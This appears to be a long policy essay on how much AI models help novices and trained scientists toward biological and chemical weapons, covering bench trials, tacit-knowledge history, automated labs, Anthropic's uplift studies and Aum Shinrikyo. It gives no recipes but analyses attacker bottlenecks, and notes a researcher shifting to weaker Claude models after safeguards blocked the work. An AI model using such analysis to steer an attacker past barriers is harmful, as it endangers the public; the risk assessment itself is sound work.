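Neither Active Site nor Los Alamos included a group of novices who received complete, correct instructions written by an expert, but no AI. If such a group did well, the other novices had probably lacked explicit knowledge, whereas if it also failed, they had probably lacked hands-on skill. Without this comparison, it is hard to say how much of the problem better advice could solve.

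The trial can't show whether a novice could obtain dangerous materials, set up a laboratory, produce a harmful quantity or deliver it to victims. The laboratory work was also easier in some ways than building a dangerous virus. Active Site says the harmless virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, and participants did the tasks separately, without carrying their own products through the whole process. The 5 to 7% who finished the core sequence therefore didn't show that they could build a dangerous virus.

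If 6% of people with this background can complete the basic tasks with a good laboratory and the internet, a large population contains many such people, even though the effect of AI is small. They would still lack access to such a laboratory, the remaining skills and, in nearly every case, any wish to cause harm.

### Newer models and better trials

An agent can't simply take over a novice's laboratory work the way it took over the hacking in RAND's retest, but better models could still help by giving fewer wrong answers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on problems from the Active Site trial, including on choices of materials that the earlier models got wrong.

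How much more accurate advice would help depends on why the novices failed. If bad advice was the main obstacle, a similar trial with 2026 models could find a much larger effect, particularly in DNA assembly, but if the novices struggled mostly with the physical handling, better advice might add only a little. Checking the advice on paper can't distinguish these possibilities, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what novices can do with the newest models, even if it was accurate for the older ones.

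Newer models also have weaknesses that matter to novices. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested AI agents on 20 decisions real laboratories had faced about what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria on average. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. When given one-sentence hints, they showed knowledge they had failed to apply. A trained biologist might supply such a hint without much thought, but a novice probably wouldn't know one was needed. These decisions were in drug discovery and genomics, however, and following an established procedure may require less judgment.

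Repeating the bench trial is the obvious way to find out, but it takes eight weeks, which is too long to do for every new model. Righetti, who helped lead the Active Site trial, described its lessons for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti proposes large trials about every six months to check whether the faster benchmark tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

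He thinks finding people who could organize the trial was harder than funding it. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which is between his figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Much of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for the same participants to use is relatively cheap.

Researchers also need to choose tasks more carefully. Active Site's core sequence was so hard that too few people succeeded to allow a comparison, while the Los Alamos task was easy enough that most people without AI completed it with some help. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI. Such tasks make it easier to notice if AI enables people to do work they otherwise couldn't, but a small or moderate benefit will be hard to detect if nearly everyone with AI fails too. They also suggest dividing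 the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Researchers could then see whether AI helps with the later stages, which many of Active Site's participants never reached.

Righetti also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them. They could underestimate it because participants may still be learning to use the models, and other companies may later build tools that make the same models more useful. But a paid volunteer in a well-stocked laboratory has fewer problems to solve than someone working in secret, which could make the trials overestimate it. The Active Site trial did establish how novices perform without AI, which experts had disagreed about. If a future trial found that AI raised completion from about 7% to 22%, that baseline would make it much clearer that something had changed.

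## Can hands-on laboratory skill be put into words?

Most of the novices in the Active Site trial failed. What their failure implies about later AI models depends on whether words can convey laboratory skill. If they can, the novices lacked knowledge that a better model could supply. If people gain the skill only through practice, it is more like labor, because someone has to spend the time practicing however good the advice is.

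A middle position is that good advice shortens practice without replacing it. Suppose an attacker has 2,000 hours, needs 1,600 hours of practice before an attempt has any chance of success, and spends 40 hours on each serious attempt. He has time for 10 attempts. If a model's advice halved the practice he needed, he would have time for 30. If he instead needed 2,400 hours of practice, he would have no time for a serious attempt without the advice, but time for 20 with it.

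These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to find. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that measuring how long people take to learn such skills would be a major advance. She has tried to measure how quickly people lose them, and found that the rate depends on where they work.

### Tips, hands and teams

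In the same interview, she tells a story about Soviet physicists who reported such good measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists suspected them of lying. The method involves hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of its scientists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts that he greased the thread with oil from his skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists then needed about a year to get equally good results.

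The choice of grease is a tip that fits in one sentence, and an AI model that had read it could pass it on. But getting the right amount of oil on the thread took practice, even for experienced scientists who had watched someone do it.

Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that bodily skill of this kind is common in biology. Written instructions may say to handle a liquid gently, but how gently depends on the material, the volume and the instrument, and experienced researchers adjust the pressure of their thumb by feel. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was exaggerated, and that basic coordination is enough for most liquids. The Active Site trial supports the reader's view for the simplest work, since most novices passed its liquid-handling warm-up even without AI.

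Teams also have knowledge that none of their members fully possesses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this communal knowledge and says it tends to disappear when a team splits up. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their institutes so they would not take their skills abroad. She initially thought this was sensible, but later concluded that where the important knowledge was communal, the payments helped preserve it by keeping the teams together.

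An AI model can pass on tips and may replace some of the specialists a person working alone would otherwise have to consult. But it can't pass on what a team never wrote down, and the user still has to practice the techniques by hand.

### Weapons programs that had the instructions

The best-known argument that words are not enough to pass on a skill comes from the history of nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designers have crucial knowledge that equations and diagrams leave out. They argued that if every designer retired without training a successor, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and making them again would partly mean reinventing them.

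In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the original project. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, acknowledges that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay can't be attributed to missing skill alone.

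Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory that opened in 1952, provides a cleaner comparison. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes how its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the original laboratory at Los Alamos. Their first two tests still failed. Secrecy between countries can't explain the failures, though the designers had made their task harder by trying new designs.

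Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons program, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. This matters for terrorism because a terrorist may not need a weapon that meets military standards.

Written sources seem to be more useful when the task is only to design something. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an experiment at Livermore in which three physicists with no background in nuclear weapons had to design one from unclassified information. It tested whether they could produce a credible design, not whether they could build the weapon.

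Biological weapons programs had similar problems. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received extensive instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon developed in Russia. Production took five years. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the Russian facility came to work beside them, and they then needed three more years of testing to adapt the process to the site.

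She and a colleague also interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet programs. Vector, a Soviet institute, recruited leading virologists, but they still spent about five years learning weapons work, even with training from experienced scientists from another facility. Veterans of the American program, which started with no such teachers, said they had needed about two decades.

When she asked veterans whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, they at first said it would be easy, but they changed their minds after she had them go through the work stage by stage. People who have mastered a skill may forget how much they had to learn. But almost any project sounds harder when someone lists every stage, so the change of mind doesn't establish which answer was right.

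### Was the barrier skill or management?

These histories may exaggerate the importance of skill because secret programs are bad places to learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself argues that organization and management matter as much as individual expertise. Secret programs separate groups of staff to avoid detection, which also prevents them from learning from one another. In some programs, people who feared punishment for failure reported false results.

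This part of her argument weakens the claim that nobody could have put the missing knowledge into words. If a program struggled because security rules stopped colleagues from talking, some of what they lacked could probably have been put into words. An attacker who can ask an AI model for help depends less on colleagues for that kind of knowledge. He also has no bureaucracy to keep information from him, although if he works alone he lacks a team's combined experience.

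The programs also aimed to do more than many terrorists would. Governments wanted reliable weapons they could produce in quantity, so the two decades American scientists needed is not an estimate of how long a small group would take to cause some harm.

Ordinary science offers better evidence on skill because secrecy and military requirements don't complicate the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year at a New York laboratory learning to make one preparation from cells. He succeeded there but could not repeat the work back in Belgium. The scientists involved suspected that the water was different.

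By then, the researcher had the skill but lacked a fact about his own laboratory. A good adviser, human or AI, might have suggested checking the water, but the researcher would still have had to run experiments to find out whether that was the problem. His failure is stronger evidence that even a trained person needs time to adapt to a new place than that the missing knowledge could not be put into words.

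### The case that words are enough

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains their reasoning. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once someone expresses it. They then divide the supposed barrier into separate abilities and argue that AI models can describe many of them.

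Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for an attack in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned what he needed from the internet. They judge his work more complex than the laboratory operations used with animal viruses. They also questioned three leading AI models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. They conclude that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

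Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that better tools can turn into words. The disagreement is partly about definitions and partly about how much a person would still have to learn after a model had explained everything it could. Brent and McKelvey's conversations with models show that the models can explain a lot, but they can't show how much a novice would still be unable to do.

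The Active Site novices used newer models than Brent and McKelvey did, yet often received wrong advice. This may be because Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could judge the answers. If so, their results are better evidence of the help available to someone with relevant training than of the help a novice would get.

According to his own notes, the bomber had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and repeatedly solve unexpected problems, so the written sources were not enough by themselves. His case is good evidence that a determined person can learn demanding technical work without a teacher, but much of what replaced the teacher was persistence, which is a form of labor.

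A single success also doesn't show how many similar people failed. If 20 amateurs had tried something comparable and only he succeeded, the success rate would be 5%, but if 2,000 had tried, it would be 0.05%. Amateurs who give up rarely leave a public record, so it is hard to tell which figure is closer. The case does show that such projects are possible without formal training, and even a very low success rate could be alarming if each success might kill many people.

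It is also unclear how well the example applies to biology. Brent and McKelvey compare the complexity of the two kinds of work, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms are less predictable than other weapons materials and that experience with one organism helps little with another. A biological procedure with fewer steps could still take longer to learn if its results vary for reasons the novice can't see.

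The strongest cases on both sides fit the view that the need for tacit knowledge mainly slows people down. The Soviet bomb designers, the British physicists and the Norwegian bomber all succeeded after long trial and error. An AI model that explained their mistakes sooner might have saved them some of that time. The bench trials have only begun to measure how much time it would save in biology.

### Putting the skill into machines

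If a machine can perform a skill, nobody has to describe it to a novice. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine, and their staff only have to learn to operate it.

Cloud laboratories apply this idea to whole experiments. A customer specifies the work through software, and automated equipment at another site carries it out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says they are best suited to established operations and less suited to work that needs unusual equipment, constant improvisation or an expert's hands-on skill. They may also be rarer than people assume, as the title of *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* suggests.

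AI can now direct some of this equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes three laboratory tests in which a robot following AI-written instructions assembled DNA correctly. Another system, BioMARS, grew cells about as well as people working by hand. Active Site's novices attempted both kinds of work by hand, and few managed the DNA assembly.

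In November 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a more ambitious system, AutoDNA. Its agents plan experiments, run them and revise the plans based on the results. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江庆龄, 2026) reports that in one demonstration the equipment performed 11,382 operations to store digital information in DNA and recover it accurately.

Turner (2026) argues in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that these labs reduce the practical skill their users need but still depend on other people's expertise. People built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns. The demonstrations did not involve manipulating living cells, and the researchers did not measure how much AutoDNA would help a novice.

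Automating the handling also doesn't remove the need for judgment. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes agents that use laboratory robots to test and improve molecules. In one case, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognize its target. 张梦然 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that the system then changed its approach and got better results in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still check the plans and supervise the robots.

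Physical breakdowns are another reason to keep skilled people nearby. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes an automated materials laboratory at Berkeley that works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. Such delays may do more harm in biology, since living material can change or die in the meantime.

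Olvera says experts must also calibrate the equipment for each new procedure. But even the most skeptical biosecurity experts interviewed for the essay thought general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. If the robots could learn suitable settings from thousands of experiments, nobody would need to put a skilled person's judgments into words.

Until then, automation mostly moves the need for skill from the person who wants an experiment to the people who build and run the laboratory. An attacker would need such people's expertise to set up his own automated laboratory. If he used someone else's, the people running it would have to cooperate, or at least not notice what he was doing. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) says that screening at the point where digital designs become physical experiments is still largely voluntary. It cites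 a proposal for cloud laboratories to verify their customers and form a security consortium like the one commercial gene synthesis companies already have.

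## What does AI add for people who are already trained?

Someone with a biology degree or a doctorate starts much closer to a dangerous result than the novices in the bench trials did. They have worked in a laboratory, know what to ask and can often recognize a bad answer. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. There are fewer skilled people, but they would need less help from AI to do serious harm.

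### Why the middle of the skill range might gain most

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects AI to help people in the middle of the skill range most. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he described a 2024 paper he coauthored that compared novices, highly capable individuals, and groups at three levels of capability. The strongest groups could already do terrible things without AI, and novices would probably fail even with it. People in between know enough to use AI's advice but still have gaps it could fill.

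His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pictured this as an S-shaped curve, with the chance of success rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as skill increases. In an invented example, AI triples everyone's odds of success:

| Person | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0 | 2 |
| Trained scientist | 30% | 56% | 1.9 | 263 |
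| Leading specialist | 95% | 98% | 1.03 | 33 |

AI gives novices the largest uplift as a ratio, but it adds far more successes per trained scientist than per novice. Novices would add more successes in total only if more than about 130 of them tried for every trained scientist who did.

The example assumes that everyone uses AI equally well. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They expect experts to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, rather than basic competence. AI would then supply knowledge to people with some training and mostly labor to experts.

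Who counts as in the middle depends on the task. Wiblin pointed out that novices might gain the most on a simple attack, while only a state program might be close enough to succeed at something no one has done before. Moulange added that a top academic laboratory might also be close enough.

Trained people are also not especially rare. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. As in Righetti's model, the concern is the very few who would misuse their skill. Moulange's example is an anthrax expert at a US biodefense laboratory who allegedly sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although this has never been proved conclusively.

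Moulange thinks AI companies have focused too much on novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit for trials. He compares biology with programming, where coding agents help software engineers more than people who have never written code.

In early 2024, OpenAI made one of the few direct comparisons between skill levels by asking 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. This fits the idea that people need some expertise to use AI well, but neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old.

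### Can trained biologists write a working plan?

Anthropic has run a series of trials in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in biological weapons or defense, write a complete laboratory plan for producing a virus. Graders score each plan out of 96 points and check for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working. The AI models used in these trials had their safeguards removed.

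In the first of two recent trials, Anthropic reported a 1.97-fold uplift for people using Claude Opus 4.5 over people with only the internet. In the second, people using Claude Mythos Preview earned an average of 0.64 of the available points, compared with 0.37 for the internet-only group, a ratio of about 1.7. The lower ratio doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful, because the second trial's internet-only group had only six people. If one of them had scored 0.3 lower, the ratio would have been 2.

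The number of critical failures is a better guide to whether a plan would work. The figures for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic, and the figures for the two older models come from *Section 2*, an online summary of the same results.

| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
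| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The results did not improve steadily from one model to the next. Everyone had 16 hours, but people in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread them over four days instead of three, which may have helped.

Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable, and no group came close. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, a plan from a group averaging 4.3 failures would have less than a 1% chance of containing none, compared with about 15% for a group averaging 1.8. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the weaker plans, so the best biologists probably had a better chance than these figures suggest. A trained person might also notice and correct a mistake during the work. But Anthropic stresses that the procedure is difficult even for experts with a perfect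 plan.

The agent alone did about as well as the biologists did with the same model, so the biologists do not seem to have added much, although a comparison of so few plans could easily have missed a moderate difference. Their general training may not have helped them spot mistakes in a specialized procedure. The task also had a published solution, which suits a model good at combining existing knowledge.

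In a separate trial, Anthropic asked people with PhD training to write complete scenarios for a catastrophic attack. Their plans and those produced by an AI agent all had critical shortcomings, while experts in the field consistently produced largely feasible plans. In this trial, AI did not close the gap between general scientific training and relevant expertise.

These results can be compared only loosely with those for novices, because the two groups had different tasks and different models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 and raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. That gain in accuracy is proportionally larger than in either of Anthropic's trials, but it is only about 12 percentage points, compared with 27 for the biologists using Mythos Preview. An S-shaped curve would produce this pattern.

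All these studies scored written answers or plans. As of May 2026, apparently no published trial had tested whether AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work. The human tests that Anthropic described in September 2026 still covered only research and planning. Transformer reported in early 2026 that leading AI companies were said to be investing in laboratory trials, so trials with experts may now be under way.

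This is a large gap, because trained people may already have the manual skills that many novices lacked. If so, better advice could help them more at the bench than it helped the novices. But they may also know enough to succeed without it. A trial could test both possibilities by giving trained biologists and novices the same tasks, including some that trained biologists often fail, with and without AI.

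### Is a missing specialist a shortage of knowledge or labor?

Even experts have gaps in their own fields. In a virology troubleshooting test that Moulange described, experts scored 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties. Teams of experts scored about 40%, and the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%. A model could therefore tell many experts something they didn't know, at least when someone else had already framed the problem.

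Anthropic also asks experts to try to plan an attack with a new model's help and to rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. In the pre-release tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2, which means that it "saves expert meaningful time" and fills gaps in neighboring fields. A 3 means that using the model is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

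The scale makes it hard to tell whether the model saved labor or supplied knowledge. An expert who saved two weeks of reading and an expert who learned something essential about an unfamiliar field could both give a score of 2. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas they knew least about, which suggests it supplied knowledge. One of them cautioned that people may only think it helps more there because they can't recognize mistakes outside their own field.

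Anthropic tested more directly whether AI can replace a specialist. It gave teams a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired someone skilled at using AI with a biologist, who was either a specialist in plant disease or a generalist. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that two of the three generalist teams using Claude Mythos 5 had outperformed all three specialist teams. Generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

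When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The specialists were still better at spotting technical details, including a trade-off the model had not mentioned. Together, the exercises suggest that AI can replace much of a specialist's knowledge on some planning tasks. But no group worked without AI, so the generalists might have done nearly as well as the specialists without it. Seven of the nine participants in the second exercise, however, said the task would have been impossible without the model.

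AI may also have saved the teams a lot of labor in the first exercise. They finished in 16 hours. Nobody measured how long the same work would have taken without AI, but graders estimated 40 to 95 working days, with an average of 72.5. At eight hours a day, the average estimate is 580 hours, or about 36 times as long. If the graders meant days of work by one person, the ratio is about half that, because each team had two members.

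The two savings are hard to separate because a generalist without AI could have spent some of those 72.5 days learning what the specialists already knew. Someone with a good scientific education can often fill gaps in explicit knowledge by reading, given enough time, while a novice might not understand the same literature after a year. An experiment could help separate the two by giving trained people without AI several months to do what the AI-assisted teams did in 16 hours. If they matched those teams, AI would have mainly saved the teams labor.

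Expertise still matters when people use AI. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's own science fellows had to draw on their subject knowledge to get useful answers, and their plans were only marginally feasible. Transformer reports that, in tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 generally helped experts work faster but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor judgment.

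Anthropic has become more worried in its overall assessments, although it remains uncertain. It concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new biological weapon, but could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. It reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns more strongly that Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general release, could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else.

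These judgments come from a small group of people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic for relying mostly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. With a panel that small, replacing one or two members could change the median rating.

### What working scientists asked Claude to do

Tests show what AI can do for trained people, but not what they want from it. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for dual-use biological research. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm, so the cases are evidence about how trained people use AI, but not about how terrorists use it.

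Anthropic did not divide the help into labor and knowledge, so the last column is an interpretation of its descriptions.

| Case | Help from Claude | What it seems to have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Virus research | Editing of research findings | Labor |
| 2. Virus research at an early stage | Study design, data analysis, interpretation and editing | Mostly labor |
| 3. Proposed virus research | A complete grant application | Both |
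| 4. Computational design of toxin-based molecules, with a medical goal | Development of a database and design software | Both |
| 5. Computational redesign of toxins, largely for medicine | Research assistance and progress reports | Both |

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged the help to be "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Designing a study usually requires scientific knowledge, so "clerical" is an odd word for it. But the researcher worked at a credible institution and probably already had that knowledge, so Claude may mainly have saved time on work the researcher could have done alone.

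Anthropic's safeguards blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones that could not do biology at an expert level. The description therefore also reflects the limits of those models, and the researcher may have wanted much more help.

In the third case, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and strategies for dealing with setbacks. Scientists can spend weeks on such an application, so Claude probably saved a lot of labor. If the applicant could not have thought of the hypothesis, Claude also supplied knowledge.

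Anthropic doesn't say how good the application was or whether it won funding, and it can't know how much of the thinking the applicant had already done. Anthropic assumes for safety purposes that Opus 5 could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but judges that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A model like that could write a competent application, since many ordinary scientists do.

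A successful funding application brings in money for staff, equipment and materials, so an hour of AI writing could ease shortages that AI can't fix directly. But the funder would still have to approve the project, and the laboratory would still have to do the experiments.

In the fourth and fifth cases, the research itself took place largely on a computer, so Claude could do more of it. A biologist who can't program might gain a new ability, while one who can would mainly save time. Anthropic doesn't report how well either scientist can program.

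In a wider search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. In the cases of concern, Claude's help ranged from organizing documents to real research assistance.

The five cases can't show that trained people lack only labor. Anthropic sees what people type to Claude but not what goes wrong in their laboratories, and a scientist struggling with a technique might ask a colleague instead. People also tend to bring AI the tasks it does well, so frequent requests for writing and analysis don't prove that those tasks were holding their research back.

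### How much does saving desk work help?

How much AI helps trained people depends on how much of their project is desk work. A hypothetical project might take a trained scientist 300 hours of reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 700 hours of laboratory work.

| What AI changes | Desk hours | Laboratory hours | Total | Projects in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
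| Desk work becomes ten times as fast | 30 | 700 | 730 | 1.4 |
| Better planning also halves the laboratory work | 30 | 350 | 380 | 2.6 |

Even if desk work took no time, the scientist could complete only about 1.4 times as many projects. To gain much more, he would need advice good enough to prevent failed experiments, or someone else to do the laboratory work. Bad advice could easily cancel the saving. If a plausible mistake in an AI-written plan added 270 hours of laboratory work, the project would take as long as it would without AI.

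## In chemical attacks, is the shortage know-how, materials or delivery?

AI companies often assess chemical and biological weapons together, but attackers may face different obstacles with each. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran both a biological and a chemical weapons program, with the same leaders, money and motive. Its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, while its two main chemical attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

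### One cult, two weapons programs

Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its worldwide membership at about 50,000 and its assets at more than $1 billion. The cult acquired over 100 tons of chemical ingredients and employed chemists in a secret production plant.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, presented the study, he explained why the cult's chemical and biological programs had different results. He thought tacit knowledge was a much bigger obstacle in biology, because growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas people with the right training in chemistry can "follow the recipe" (GSN, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

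The cult's biological program fits this explanation. The cult tried to spread botulinum toxin in 1990 and anthrax in 1993, without any known human casualties. One member fell into a tank of supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. He expects it would have failed at a later stage even if it had, so fixing any one problem would probably not have been enough.

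The comparison is imperfect because the two programs' staff were not equally suited to their work. The head of the biological program had trained in virology and had little experience with bacteria, while the chemists were working in their own field. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the staff's expertise rather than the difficulty of the work. Aum also came to treat chemical weapons as a substitute for the biological ones that had failed, so the chemical program may have received more attention.

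Danzig and his coauthors still concluded that biological weapons are probably much harder for terrorists to make than chemical ones. Fox News' *Study* quotes their rule of thumb that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum took far longer than weeks to use chemical weapons. It was building facilities for them by the fall of 1990, but its first deadly sarin attack came in 1994.

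### Why did it take years and kill so few?

Aum learned by trial and error, and the police sometimes interrupted its work. In 1990, they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig called the police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax" but found that their occasional actions led the cult to shelve its weapons work several times.

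Aum was also short of people it could trust. Bleek says that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out crimes, including the chemical and biological attacks. Ordinary followers helped staff the production facilities, probably often without knowing what they were for. Recruiting another thousand followers would have done little to ease this shortage. An AI model that took over planning and research might have helped by reducing the number of people who had to know about the attacks, although it might have refused if it recognized the plan.

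The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, though some of the injured may have had only mild symptoms. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes the sarin as "a hastily produced quantity", which suggests that the attackers' lack of time limited the harm.

Delivery also limited Aum Shinrikyo. Danzig and his coauthors found that the cult never worked out how to spread its weapons with any precision. In 1994, it tried to kill judges who were hearing a case against it, but the wind shifted. The judges survived, and eight people died in a nearby apartment building. By then the cult had the knowledge and materials to make a nerve agent, so a lack of either was not the main reason the attack missed its targets.

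### Was the cult just incompetent?

Bleek thinks Aum's biological program failed as much because of bungling as because the work was inherently difficult. Before the 1990 attacks, mice exposed to the cult's supposed toxin showed no ill effects, but the cult used it anyway. Leaders of the weapons programs exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. After repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

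If bungling was the main problem, a better-run group might do far more harm with far less money. But the people most likely to want a massacre may also be bad at running a laboratory. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) argues that cults may be among the organizations least suited to such work, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere discourages sound scientific judgment.

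Bungling also doesn't fully explain why the two programs had different results. Asahara and his inner circle oversaw both, but only the chemical program produced a weapon that killed people. This suggests that bad management is less of an obstacle to making a chemical weapon than a biological one, at least when the staff include trained chemists.

Better advice might not have saved the biological program. The cult could have learned from an AI model that its product was probably harmless, but its tests on mice had already given it good reason to think so. The cult ignored those results, and a group that does that may also ignore a chatbot.

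### Ingredients as the barrier

Aum could buy the materials and equipment it needed on the open market. That was before 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The treaty bans chemical weapons and controls many of the ingredients used to make them.

In *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that these controls have stopped amateurs more than a lack of chemical knowledge has. Police have uncovered more than a dozen plots involving ricin, a poison from a common plant, but he knows of no publicly documented attempt by an amateur to make a nerve agent. He attributes the difference to nerve agents' ingredients, which are scarce and closely watched.

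The pattern fits his explanation, but it also fits others. Amateurs may choose ricin because it is familiar or because they doubt they could make anything else, and the authorities may not have publicized every failed attempt. If controls stop people at the start, nobody finds out whether they could have done the chemistry. Aum got past that point and still needed trained chemists and several years.

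Skill can't replace a missing ingredient, but controls on ingredients are never perfect, so it helps to treat access to them as one more stage that some people pass. In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a chemical attack. Of these, 2% can get the ingredients, 30% of those can make the weapon, and 20% of those can deliver it effectively.

| Change | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
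| Everyone with the ingredients can make the weapon | 4 |
| Everyone with the weapon can deliver it | 6 |
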